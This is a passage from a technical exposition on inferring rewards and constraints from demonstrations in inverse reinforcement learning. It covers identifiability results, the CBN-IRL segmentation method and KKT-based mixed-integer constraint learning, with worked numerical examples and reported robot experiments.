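The first term is a reward computed from the choice frequencies, equal to 1/β times the logarithm of each action's probability (plus a constant when there is only one state). The second is any potential shaping. The third is the sum of the active budgets' costs, each weighted by any non-negative amount. In the one-state courtyard, shaping can only add a constant to both rewards, so the gap is 1.10 + λ for any λ ≥ 0. These are the gaps along the flat arm of the L, and the true one has λ = 0.9.

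If no budget is active, the third term vanishes and only shaping remains. This agrees with *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which characterised the rewards that lead to a given policy without constraints. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the unconstrained result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, rewards can also vary freely wherever the demonstrator never goes.

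The same problem arises with untaken actions when f allows a demonstrator to never take an action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by removing the cap and replacing the entropy with half the squared length of μ. With rewards of 0 and 2, the demonstrator then takes the second action every time, and would do so whenever its reward was higher by at least 1. Any lower reward for the first action would therefore still fit the data.

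The theorem assumes known budgets, but it also implies that any reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly when the budgets are unknown. Given any reward, the learner can define a cost as that reward minus the reward computed from the frequencies, adding a constant if necessary to keep the cost from going negative. It can then set the budget to exactly the amount of this cost that the demonstrator incurred. The chosen reward then has the form that the theorem requires, with a multiplier of 1.

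Someone with g = −5 would walk five extra steps to stay off the grass, beyond the two that crossing saves. A rule that detours may make up at most a quarter of all trips would explain why they still cross on 75% of trips. The L didn't include this case because it allowed only caps on crossing. Without some restriction on the possible constraints, unlimited demonstrations in one environment cannot rule out any reward. This is an extreme form of the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues warn about when they say that inferring rewards and constraints together can substantially amplify the ambiguity of inferring either.

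### What transfer requires

Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour when the rules change. If the groundskeeper removed the cap, the demonstrator would cross on 88% of trips, but a robot that had learned the merged reward would still cross on 75%. A robot that knew about the cap and picked some other reward from the flat arm could cross on anywhere from 75% to nearly 100% of trips. If the groundskeeper instead tightened the cap to 50%, the demonstrator and both robots would cross on 50% of trips, because every gap on the L is large enough to reach the new limit.

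Shaping causes errors when the dynamics change. Suppose roadworks swap the destinations of two turnings, so that the second leads to the bakery instead of the first. The shaped reward still subtracts 9 for taking the first turning, which no longer leads to a bonus. It subtracts nothing for taking the second, which now leads to a bonus of 9. A robot using this reward would favour the second turning by 18 more than the neighbour does.

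Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to all similar dynamics and all budget thresholds if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. This condition is sufficient because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision. To prove that it is also necessary, they first loosen the budgets until none is active. Two rewards that still lead to the same behaviour can then differ only by shaping. But the possible shaping terms depend on the dynamics, because each term includes the expected value of h at the next state. They construct two sets of dynamics, both as close to the original as desired, for which the only shaping terms in common are constants. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under both sets can therefore differ only by a constant.

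If the learner considers every possible reward and the task has more than one state, demonstrations in one environment never meet this requirement, because shaping alone leaves one free number per state. The requirement is strict. Behaviour must be identical across a whole neighbourhood of dynamics and every threshold, while a robot may need to work in only one new place. Cao and colleagues show, for the unconstrained case, that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can remove the shaping ambiguity.

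### Restricting the features

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common response to this kind of ambiguity is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do this by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, and give a test for whether the features are restrictive enough:

rank [Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank [E − γP, Ψ]

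The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. The columns of Φ are the features, and Ψ contains the costs. The columns of E − γP generate all the potential shaping, where P contains the transition probabilities and E assigns each state's potential to its actions. If the equation holds, no nonzero reward built from the features equals a combination of shaping and costs, so the demonstrations determine the reward exactly, even when budgets are active.

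In the two-route courtyard, no choice of features passes the test, because a constant and a penalty on crossing can produce every possible pair of rewards. Adding a third route fixes this. Suppose a paved alley saves one step, the cap on crossing is 50%, and the only feature is the number of steps saved. If each step is worth 1, the demonstrator takes the detour on 13% of trips, the alley on 37% and the grass on 50%. The cap doesn't affect the choice between the alley and the detour, so taking the alley about 2.7 times as often as the detour implies that a step is worth 1, and therefore that crossing is worth 2.

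This works only because the demonstrator has no separate preference about grass. If the learner added "walks on grass" as a second feature, that column of Φ would equal the cost in Ψ and the test would fail. The rank condition restores identification by assuming that the demonstrator's preferences can't reproduce the cost that the budget limits. In the courtyard, this assumes away the ambiguity between constraint and preference. The test also requires the learner to know the dynamics and costs, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list as a limitation.

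### A test on a 36-cell grid

To check the theory, they simulated an agent that could move in four directions on a grid of 36 cells. Each move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise put the agent in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none. The agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

The learner received the agent's exact occupancy measure. In one version it could assign rewards only to the grid's 20 edge cells, which passes the rank test. In the other it could assign rewards to all 36 cells, which fails the test. Each version was run with a learner that knew the budgets and with one that ignored them. Each learner searched for a reward that made the agent's behaviour as close to optimal as possible, and returned a single reward without probabilities.

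They then computed the best behaviour for each learned reward, first with the original budgets and then without them. Each error below is the total absolute difference between that behaviour's occupancy measure and the true agent's, so it can range from 0 to 2.

| Learner | Cells with a reward | Error with the same budgets | Error with no budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the budgets | 20 edge cells | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
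| Knows the budgets | All 36 | 0.000002 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the budgets | 20 edge cells | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the budgets | All 36 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The learner that knew the budgets and considered only edge cells recovered the reward almost perfectly. When it considered all 36 cells, it reproduced the behaviour under the original budgets but made a small error (0.021) once the budgets were removed, as the theory predicts when the rank condition fails. Meeting the rank condition guarantees transfer, but transfer can still go well when the condition isn't met.

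Ignoring the budgets was much more harmful. With all 36 cells available, the learner could include penalties for the restricted areas in its reward, and it did fairly well while the budgets stayed in place. When the budgets were removed, the agent still tended to avoid those areas because of the penalties, even though it was now free to enter them. With only the edge cells available, the learner could not represent the penalties properly and did poorly even under the original budgets. The experiment didn't change the dynamics, so it tests only the part of the transfer result that concerns thresholds.

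A second experiment replaced the exact occupancy measure with between 10 and 10,000 recorded trajectories, each 10,000 steps long. With more trajectories, the learner that was given the budgets came closer to the agent's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound on how many trajectories are enough. For 36 features that are each 0 or 1, about 23,000 trajectories guarantee with 95% confidence that the learned behaviour is within 0.1 of optimal. This guarantee applies to behaviour under the known budgets, and many different rewards can satisfy it.

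The accuracy of the learned reward depended more on an assumption about the reward's size. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights gave much better rewards than limiting the sum of their squares, whether or not the learner knew the budgets. The first limit favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the true reward was zero in 34 of the 36 cells. Both limits were also set to the true reward's exact size, which a real learner would not know. Like the prior on the L, these limits helped determine which reward was chosen from those that fit the data almost equally well.

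Conditions that guarantee identification with unlimited data can also be misleading when data are finite. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case without budgets in which two demonstrators share a reward but act in slightly different environments. Knowing both policies exactly would determine the reward up to a constant. But both demonstrators also look almost optimal under the negative of the true reward, and a robot that used this negated reward in a third environment would do very badly. They propose measuring how much the environments differ, since a yes-or-no rank test can't distinguish a tiny difference from a large one.

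## Inferring goals and constraints segment by segment

So far, each demonstrator has pursued one reward under one set of constraints from start to finish, but many tasks change partway through. Someone sliding a clamp along a pipe can approach the pipe from any angle, but once the clamp surrounds the pipe, the two have to stay aligned. A learner watching this task must infer where one segment ends and the next begins, as well as the reward and the constraints. A detour could then also mean that the demonstrator wanted to go somewhere else first.

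Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer segments, goals and constraints from a single demonstration. Their method, CBN-IRL (constraint-based BN-IRL), adds constraints to BN-IRL, from Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which infers only segments and goals. CBN-IRL samples from a joint posterior over all three but reports a single best estimate.

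### The model

The demonstration is a list of moves, each a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ taken there. A label zᵢ assigns each move to a segment, and each segment j has a goal state gⱼ and a constraint cⱼ.

CBN-IRL assumes that the reward is a positive constant at the goal and zero everywhere else, so it only has to learn where the goals are. It cannot represent a demonstrator who dislikes a place along the way, so it has to explain a detour by a constraint, an extra goal or chance. This assumption removes the ambiguity between constraints and preferences, but CBN-IRL still has to choose between an extra constraint and an extra goal.

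Constraints apply to features, such as the angle between the clamp and the pipe. For each feature, the method averages the values observed in a segment and forbids states that differ from this average by more than a hand-tuned tolerance ζ. For example, if the clamp stayed almost parallel to the pipe throughout a segment, the constraint requires it to stay almost parallel.

To keep the search manageable, Park and colleagues drop features that don't stay consistent over any stretch of time. Each segment then has either all the remaining constraints or none. With five features, this leaves two options per segment instead of 32, but the method can't distinguish a real constraint from a coincidence. If someone who walks around the grass also happens to stay close to the wall, the method treats either both as constraints or neither.

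The joint posterior is

p(g, c, z | D) ∝ p(z) · Πⱼ p(gⱼ, cⱼ) · Πᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ, g_zᵢ, c_zᵢ)

The last factor is the likelihood, which applies the exponential choice rule to one move at a time:

p(a | s, g, c) = exp(β Q(s, a; g, c)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g, c))

The sum runs over all actions a′. Q(s, a; g, c) is the discounted reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting optimally to reach g while satisfying c. A constraint changes Q by removing every transition into a forbidden state.

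The prior on goals allows only states that the demonstrator visited. The prior on labels, p(z), is a *Chinese restaurant process*. If n − 1 other moves have labels, the next move joins a segment containing m of them with probability m/(n − 1 + η) and starts a new segment with probability η/(n − 1 + η). Larger values of η therefore produce more segments. The process is *nonparametric*, meaning that the number of segments can grow with the data.

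### How the sampler works

There are far too many combinations of labels, goals and constraints to check them all. Park and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly redraws some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed:

1. Build a graph of possible states and find the path through it that best matches the demonstration. The graph includes some states in which objects collide, so the method has to learn to avoid collisions.
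2. Calculate Q in advance for each candidate goal and constraint. The feature averages change whenever the labels change, so the method prepares Q for a grid of possible averages and later uses the closest one.
3. For each segment, draw a goal and a constraint together, in proportion to their prior probability times the likelihood of the segment's moves.
4. For each move, draw a new label, in proportion to its probability under the restaurant process times the likelihood of the move under that segment's goal and constraint.
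5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then report the combination with the highest posterior probability among the samples.

Sampling the goal and constraint together in step 3 helps because they depend on each other. A sampler that changed them one at a time could get stuck at a wrong pair if correcting either one alone made the moves less probable.

### One goal with a ban, or two goals without

A courtyard of six squares shows how the terms of the model compete:

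| First corner | Middle of path | Second corner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Grass | Door |

The demonstrator walks along the top row, taking four steps from the start to the door when crossing the grass would take two. They may have had one goal, the door, and a ban on the grass. They may instead have had two goals, the second corner and then the door, and no ban. Or they may have had only the door as a goal and no ban, and taken the long way by chance.

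To keep the numbers simple, let each step cost 1 instead of discounting the reward, let β be 2, and assume that a segment ends when the demonstrator reaches its goal. The choice rule then gives each move these probabilities:

| Move | Door only, with ban | Second corner, then door, no ban | Door only, no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first corner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| First corner to middle | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.5 |
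| Middle to second corner | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.495 |
| Second corner to door | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| All four moves | 0.947 | 0.465 | 0.0044 |

The demonstration is only 2.04 times as likely under the ban as under two goals, mostly because of the first move. Someone heading for the second corner can get there just as quickly over the grass, so without a ban they would step onto it half the time.

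The priors make a bigger difference. Under the restaurant process, one segment of four moves is 3/η times as probable as the same moves split into the first three and the last one. With five visited squares equally likely to be goals, a second goal lowers the prior by another factor of five. If each segment has a constraint with probability π, one constrained segment has prior probability π, and two unconstrained segments have (1 − π)². Together, the odds of one goal with a ban against two goals without one are

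2.04 × (3/η) × 5 × π/(1 − π)²

With η = 1 and π = 0.5, the odds are about 61 to 1 for the ban. With π = 0.1, they fall to 3.8 to 1, and with π = 0.01, two goals are about three times as probable as the ban. Raising η to 10 divides the odds for the ban by ten. The learner can therefore reach either conclusion from the same path, depending on its prior for how common constraints and changes of goal are.

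The noise parameter β affects whether a second goal is worth adding. With π = 0.5, η = 1 and β = 2, the demonstrator is 3.5 times as likely to have had two goals as to have taken the long way by chance. When β = 1, chance is 2.4 times as probable as two goals, because a less reliable demonstrator could easily have made that mistake.

Discounting, which this example leaves out, favours extra goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) shows that BN-IRL's likelihood generally prefers goals close to the demonstrated moves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the goal reward multiplied by β is 10, and one of two available actions makes the trip two steps longer than the other. The demonstrator picks the better action 82% of the time if it leaves two steps to the goal, but only 56% of the time if it leaves twenty.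 A series of nearby goals can therefore fit a long, purposeful walk better than a single distant goal.

The formula that Park and colleagues published for step 3, like Michini and How's, sums the probabilities of a segment's moves, but the joint distribution requires their product. With the door as the goal and π = 0.5, the product makes a ban 216 times as probable as no ban, while using the sum would make it only about twice as probable.

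### Tests on simulated paths and pipes

Park and colleagues first tested the method on a path around a semicircular obstacle, where the demonstrator kept a steady distance from the wall. Both BN-IRL and CBN-IRL found two goals. BN-IRL's path did not keep a steady distance, while CBN-IRL's constraint held its path near the wall. Raising η gave BN-IRL more goals and brought its path closer to the demonstration, but CBN-IRL had the smallest error however many goals it used.

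This test used the same environment for learning and testing, so it shows only what each method can represent. In a second test, the methods learned from one winding passage and then had to stay centred between the walls of 1,000 randomly generated passages. On average, CBN-IRL followed the correct paths more closely than BN-IRL, whether BN-IRL used two goals or 16.

The main simulated experiment involved passing a clamp along a pipe with a robot arm. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe. The researchers then tested it from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipe shapes, using the same trajectory planner for every method. The baselines included a hand-written reward and MaxEnt, the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. BN-IRL and CBN-IRL each ran with a low and a high value of η, shown in that order. These are the numbers of successful attempts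 out of 100:

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| MaxEnt | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BN-IRL | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CBN-IRL | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 95 / 98 |

BN-IRL failed on every bent pipe, even with 16 or 17 goals (the paper gives both figures). Goals spaced along a straight pipe don't show how to follow a bend, whereas a constraint to stay aligned with the pipe applies to any shape. CBN-IRL needed two goals at the low setting and eight at the high one.

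These results are good evidence that the inferred constraints transfer to new shapes. They are weaker evidence that the method can distinguish constraints from rewards, because alignment was necessary in every pipe and no test had a demonstrator who stayed aligned out of preference. The five features in the pipe experiment describe progress along the pipe, distance from it, alignment with its centre, relative angle and collisions. None of them measures force, although force is one of the constraints that motivated the work.

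Park and colleagues also tested CBN-IRL on a real UR5, an industrial robot arm, in two tasks learned from demonstrations in simpler simulated scenes. In one, the robot moved a screwdriver to a point above a pegboard, then kept it at the right angle while inserting it into a hole. In the other, it brought a clamp to the end of a pipe with several bends, then kept the clamp aligned with the pipe while moving it along. A camera on the robot's wrist located the pipe. CBN-IRL had inferred two goals for each task, and the robot began applying the constraint after reaching the first one. The researchers report that both tasks succeeded but give no success rate.

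### What the single estimate leaves out

Michini and How prove that, with enough samples, reporting the most probable combination of labels and goals minimises the chance of getting any of them wrong. Park and colleagues use the same rule and pass one set of goals and constraints to the planner. Reporting a single estimate discards the dependence between goals and constraints that the samples contain.

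In the courtyard with π = 0.1 and η = 1, counting only the three explanations in the table, the probabilities are 77% for one goal with a ban, 20% for two goals and 3% for chance. The correlation between having a ban and having a second goal is about −0.91. A planner that receives only the most probable explanation treats the ban as certain. If a gardener extended the grass over the middle of the path, a robot following the ban would look for a longer way around, while one following the two goals could walk straight across.

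The most probable combination can also be less probable than a group of similar alternatives combined. With π = 0.05, one goal with a ban is still 1.7 times as probable as two goals without a ban where the first goal is the second corner. But the first goal could also have been the first corner or the middle of the path. Together, these three two-goal versions are slightly more probable than one goal with a ban, though CBN-IRL would still report the ban.

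### Does flexible labelling hide constraints?

Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, argue that CBN-IRL has trouble identifying constrained tasks because it assigns moves to segments too flexibly, but they don't test this against CBN-IRL. They also say incorrectly that CBN-IRL needs a known reward, when in fact it infers the goals. Their method learns the cost first, from stretches of the demonstrations where no unknown constraint seems to be active.

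The criticism of flexible labelling has a basis in the model, because the restaurant process ignores the order of the moves. Under its prior, separating the fourth of four moves from the others is no more likely than separating the second. Šošić and colleagues had already criticised BN-IRL for this, because it makes a change of goal hard to distinguish from a mistake. Their alternative, which uses the place or time of moves when grouping them, did better than BN-IRL on every task they tried, though those tasks involved inferring goals and not constraints.

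Flexible labelling is a particular problem when a constraint covers only part of a demonstration, because the constraint then needs its own segment. For example, a demonstration might have ten moves, with a constraint active only in the last five. With η = 1, the restaurant process makes a single segment 630 times as probable as a split between the first five moves and the last five. If segments had to be continuous, with one segment and two segments equally likely and each of the nine cutting points equally likely, a single segment would be only 9 times as probable as that split.

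To overcome a factor of 630, the constraint would have to make each of the five moves about 3.6 times as probable, leaving aside the priors on goals and constraints. With continuous segments, a factor of about 1.6 per move would be enough. Ruling out one equally good alternative doubles a move's probability, so a constraint that does this at each of the five moves would be enough with continuous segments but would fall short of the factor of 3.6. Raising η to 10 lowers the 3.6 to about 2.3, which is still above 2.

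Wrong labels can also distort the constraint, because its centre is the average of the segment's features. Suppose ten moves keep the clamp at 0° to the pipe and the tolerance is 5°. If two moves from the approach, both at 40°, end up in the same segment, the average rises to 6.7° and the constraint rules out the ten aligned moves. Labels can also be slow to converge. In one of Michini and How's tests, the goals were correct after 100 rounds of sampling, but the labels of some ambiguous moves had not converged. This matters little for a method that needs only the goals, but CBN-IRL uses the labels to determine where each constraint applies.

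Some features of CBN-IRL reduce these problems. Moves into forbidden states can't belong to a constrained segment, so a clear change in alignment helps locate the boundary. The method also checks that features stay consistent over time before using them, and during execution it follows one segment until it reaches that segment's goal. The 95 to 98 successes on the most complicated pipe show that it can identify a constrained task when the change is clear. The criticism is more convincing for short or noisy demonstrations, where a constraint rules out only a few tempting moves. Replacing the restaurant process with a prior that favours continuous segments would address the problem directly without changing the rest of the joint model.

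## Inferring constraints from optimality conditions when costs are uncertain

Park and colleagues' method returns only one explanation of a demonstration. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume a demonstrator who minimises cost, which is negative reward. They consider every combination of costs and constraints that could explain the demonstrations, and treat a place as forbidden only if it is forbidden in all of them.

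Chou and colleagues rely on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that the solution to a smooth constrained optimisation problem must satisfy, apart from some degenerate cases. Engineers normally use these conditions to find the best trajectory for known costs and constraints, but Chou and colleagues start with the trajectory and use them to infer the costs and constraints.

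### A stop at x = 3

A demonstrator walks down a dark corridor and stops 3 metres from the entrance. They may have wanted to go exactly that far, or they may have wanted to go further and met a wall. Let θ be the target and c the position of the wall, and let the cost of stopping at x be half the squared distance to the target, ½(x − θ)². The slope of this cost is x − θ, and the KKT conditions are

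(x − θ) + λ = 0

x ≤ c, λ ≥ 0, λ(x − c) = 0

The first line is the *stationarity* equation. λ is the wall's multiplier, the rate at which the cost would fall if the wall moved back. The last condition makes λ zero unless the demonstrator is standing at the wall. With x = 3, there are two kinds of solution:

- **No active wall:** λ = 0 and θ = 3, with the wall anywhere at or beyond 3.
- **An active wall:** c = 3 and λ = θ − 3, with the target anywhere beyond 3. If the target is 5, for example, the equation reads (3 − 5) + 2 = 0.

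These solutions form an L with its corner at (3, 3) when θ is plotted against c. The capped crossings in the courtyard produced the same shape because there, too, the learner observed only the smaller of two unknowns.

A dislike of moving along the corridor can explain the same behaviour as the wall. Suppose someone is drawn to 5 but incurs a penalty of 2 for each metre. Their cost is ½(x − 5)² + 2x, which equals ½(x − 3)² plus a constant, so they behave like someone whose target is 3. The 2 in the stationarity equation could therefore be either a wall's multiplier or the strength of a dislike.

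A second trip can help if it shares a parameter with the first. Suppose the learner knows that the second target is exactly one metre beyond the first, perhaps because the demonstrator is visiting the next office along. The place where they stop then determines the wall, the target or both:

| Second stop | First target | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 m or more | 3 m |
| 3.4 m | 3 m | 3.4 m |
| 4 m | 3 m | 4 m or more |

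### The conditions for a whole trajectory

In a real task, the learner applies the same conditions to every state and action of a trajectory ξ at once:

1. **Feasibility.** ξ satisfies the known constraints, which include the laws of motion and the start and goal, and also the unknown ones, g(ξ, c) ≤ 0.
2. **Non-negative multipliers.** Every inequality has a multiplier of at least zero.
3. **Complementary slackness.** An inequality's multiplier is zero unless the trajectory meets that inequality with equality.
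4. **Stationarity.** The slopes of the cost and the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, cancel:

∇cost(ξ, θ) + λₖ∇gₖ(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, c) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all states and actions. The known inequality constraints gₖ have multipliers λₖ, and the known equality constraints h have multipliers ν. All the demonstrations share the same θ and c, but each has its own multipliers. The learner must find θ, c and multipliers that satisfy all the conditions.

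The conditions use only slopes at the demonstrated trajectory, so they require it to be only *locally optimal*, meaning no small change would improve it. Someone who walks around the left side of a pond can satisfy them without checking whether the right side is shorter. Chou and colleagues consider this more realistic than assuming people find the best route overall.

### Encoding the conditions as a mixed-integer program

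A mixed-integer linear program searches for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, where some of the numbers must be whole. The KKT conditions don't fit this format directly. One difficulty is that avoiding an obstacle involves an "or". To avoid an obstacle between c₁ and c₂ on a line, x must be at most c₁ or at least c₂. Chou and colleagues express this with variables z₁ and z₂ that can only be 0 or 1, and a very large number M:

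x ≤ c₁ + M(1 − z₁), x ≥ c₂ − M(1 − z₂), z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1

The first inequality applies when z₁ is 1, but when z₁ is 0, M makes it so loose that it has no effect. The third inequality ensures that at least one of the first two applies. For boxes in more dimensions, each face has its own variable.

Complementary slackness is another difficulty, because it multiplies two unknowns. For the corridor wall, the program replaces λ(x − c) = 0 with

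λ ≤ Mz₃, c − x ≤ Mz₄, z₃ + z₄ ≤ 1

At least one of z₃ and z₄ must be 0, which forces either the multiplier or the distance to the wall to be zero.

This encoding is exact if the forbidden region is a union of boxes and the cost is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. If the slope of a boundary depends on the unknown parameters, as with an ellipse of unknown shape, stationarity contains products that the program can't represent exactly. Chou and colleagues then replace each product with a free variable that must be zero whenever the multiplier is zero. This looser program can't recover the parameters, but it can still test whether individual points are safe. If the number of boxes is unknown, the learner starts with one and adds more until the program has a solution.

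Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the equations exactly. For these, the program minimises the total violation of stationarity and complementary slackness.

According to Chou and colleagues, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger had already used the KKT conditions to recover a cost and a constraint together in 2019. The 2019 method handled only convex constraints and chose from a fixed list of candidates. The mixed-integer program searches a continuous range and can also handle nonconvex constraints, such as an obstacle in the middle of a room.

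### What every consistent pair agrees on

The program returns one cost and one constraint, but infinitely many other pairs may fit equally well. To check whether a state p is safe under all of them, the learner adds the requirement that p is forbidden and runs the program again. If there is no solution, every consistent pair permits p, so p is guaranteed safe. The learner then runs the program with p required to be permitted instead. If there is no solution, p is guaranteed unsafe. If both versions have solutions, p could be safe or unsafe.

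In the corridor, if the demonstrator stops once at 3 metres, everything up to that point is guaranteed safe, but the space beyond it could be safe or unsafe. If the demonstrator also stops at 3 metres on the trip with the further target, everything beyond 3 metres is guaranteed unsafe. The learner then knows where the wall is, even though the first target could still be anywhere from 3 metres on.

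Because testing points one by one can't cover a continuous space, a variant of the program searches for the closest point to p that at least one consistent pair forbids. Every point closer to p than that is guaranteed safe. A planner can collect these safe regions and keep its routes inside them.

Chou and colleagues prove that these classifications are correct when the demonstrations are locally optimal and the learner knows the general form of the constraint. The true cost and constraint satisfy the KKT conditions, so they are one of the consistent pairs, and anything true of every consistent pair is true of them. This argument fails if the true cost lies outside the family the learner considers. The guarantee also doesn't cover the version for imperfect demonstrations.

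### From a consistent set to a joint posterior

The *support* of a posterior is, roughly, the set of possibilities that the data have not ruled out. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes and the prior excludes no pair in advance, the consistent pairs contain the support of the joint posterior, so a state that is guaranteed unsafe has posterior probability 1 of being forbidden. The consistent pairs can also include a few pairs outside the support, because some trajectories satisfy the KKT conditions without being locally optimal.

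We can guarantee that a state is unsafe only if we assume the demonstrator makes no mistakes. The exponential choice rule allows mistakes, so under it no state could be guaranteed unsafe, just as no number of detours ruled out the possibility that the patch of grass was open.

A consistent set also contains no probabilities. In the corridor, it gives 4 metres and 9 metres the same status, since either could be safe. To compare them, suppose the learner measures the stop at 3 metres to within a few centimetres, which turns the L into a thin band. The joint posterior is then the prior restricted to that band. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres, the results depend on the prior for the wall:

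| Prior on the wall | Probability that the wall is at 3 m | Probability that 4 m is safe | Probability that 9 m is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 m | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 90% no wall, otherwise uniform | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Storing the possible targets and the possible walls separately would lose information, as the marginals did in the courtyard example. For example, a target of 5 with a wall at 7 is impossible because the demonstrator would have stopped at 5.

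In a second paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) compute a probability distribution over the constraints. They find the largest box of constraint parameter values consistent with the demonstrations, remove it and repeat until no consistent values are left. They then restrict the prior to the values in these boxes and rescale it to add up to one. They mention that the framework can also learn unknown cost parameters, but they don't compute a joint distribution over constraints and cost parameters.

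The belief rests on the strong simplifying assumption that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal. Suppose one constraint leaves two locally optimal routes and another leaves ten. A demonstrator who picked among them at random would take the observed route with probability 1/2 under the first constraint and 1/10 under the second. The route should therefore favour the first constraint by five to one, but under this assumption it favours neither.

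With this belief, a robot can enter areas that are probably safe, update the belief when it hits something, and plan again. In one simulation, a four-rotor drone had to carry a payload of unknown weight around an obstacle after a single demonstration. A planner that used the belief averaged 0.54 constraint violations, compared with 9.10 for one that avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe states. In a simulated maze, its average cost was 1.28, while a planner that stayed inside the guaranteed-safe region had a cost of 6.29. Both tests drew the true constraints from the same uniform belief that the planner used, so they don't show how it performs when that belief is wrong.

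### A robot bartender and a delivery drone

In the first of their two papers, Chou and colleagues tested the mixed-integer program on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that served drinks at a bar. People demonstrated the task five times in virtual reality. The learner had to infer 15 numbers describing the edges of the bar top and cabinet, the angles at which the arm could hold a drink without spilling it, and a zone around the customer that the arm should not enter.

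The program took 17.2 seconds and recovered the safe and unsafe regions completely, even though the demonstrations were imperfect and the guarantee didn't apply. An earlier method by the same group, which samples lower-cost trajectories and treats them as forbidden, failed to learn that the bar top and cabinet were unsafe. The experiment assumed that the demonstrators' cost was the length of the arm's path, with no unknown weights, so it tested only constraint inference.

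The quadrotor experiment did include an uncertain cost. A drone carried a delicate payload between buildings, with limits on its thrust, tilt and rotation speed as well as its position. The learner had to infer 23 constraint parameters from six computer-generated demonstrations. The true cost penalised changes in six quantities, each with a weight of 1, but the learner knew only that each weight was between 0.01 and 3.

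The program took 19.4 seconds. When one box couldn't explain the demonstrations, it added a second for the other building. It did about as well as the earlier method on simple limits, such as those on rotation speed, and better on the buildings, even though the earlier method was given the exact cost. Chou and colleagues compare the recovered regions with the true ones, but the comparison doesn't cover the accuracy of the recovered cost weights.

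This tests inference with two unknowns but leaves out the hardest case. Every cost in the allowed range penalised movement, and none could penalise flying near buildings. If the learner had allowed for such a penalty, the drone's distance from a building might have reflected a preference rather than a constraint. The rank condition on features removed the same ambiguity by assumption.

### How the choice of costs limits learning

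Chou and colleagues show how much depends on this choice in a small two-dimensional example. With a known cost, the demonstrations revealed a box-shaped obstacle exactly. They then replaced the known cost with two different families:

| Family of costs | Unknown weights | Range of each weight | What the learner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared step lengths | 2 | −5 to 5 | No safe or unsafe area |
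| Ten even powers of step length | 20 | 0.001 to 5 | The whole obstacle |

The smaller family did worse because it allowed negative weights. A demonstrator with negative weights wants a long path and would take a detour even in an empty room. The smaller family also includes weights of zero, which would cause the same problem because every path would be optimal. All the costs in the larger family penalise long steps, so only an obstacle can explain a detour. The variety of behaviour that the costs can explain therefore matters more than the number of unknown weights.

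More generally, they point out that uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the learner can infer about the constraints. It adds pairs of costs and constraints that are consistent with the demonstrations, and the learner can only conclude what holds for every such pair.

Assuming only local optimality also limits what the learner can infer. In another two-dimensional example, the learner could not classify any area as safe or unsafe, because a barrier with no thickness would have explained the demonstrated paths as well as a solid obstacle did. A learner that assumed globally optimal demonstrations could rule out the thin barrier, since a shorter path would have gone around it. Chou and colleagues prove that locally optimal demonstrations can never reveal more unsafe states than globally optimal ones. But if the demonstrator overlooked a shorter route, a learner that assumed global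 optimality would mistake that route for a forbidden one.

Demonstrations also have to reach a constraint's boundary to show where it is. In their planning paper, Chou and colleagues describe a quadrotor whose squared control effort reached 97.85 in the demonstration, with no sign that a limit was restricting it. The learner could only narrow the limit to between 97.85 and 100, the highest value it considered.

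The method also requires the equations of motion in closed form, and the number of unknowns in the program grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

### Learning the cost first

Chaubey and colleagues use complementary slackness to separate inferring the cost from inferring the unknown constraints. Where the demonstrator touches no unknown constraint, the multipliers on those constraints are zero, so the stationarity equation contains only the cost and the known constraints. They can therefore infer the cost from those parts of the demonstration without knowing the unknown constraints.

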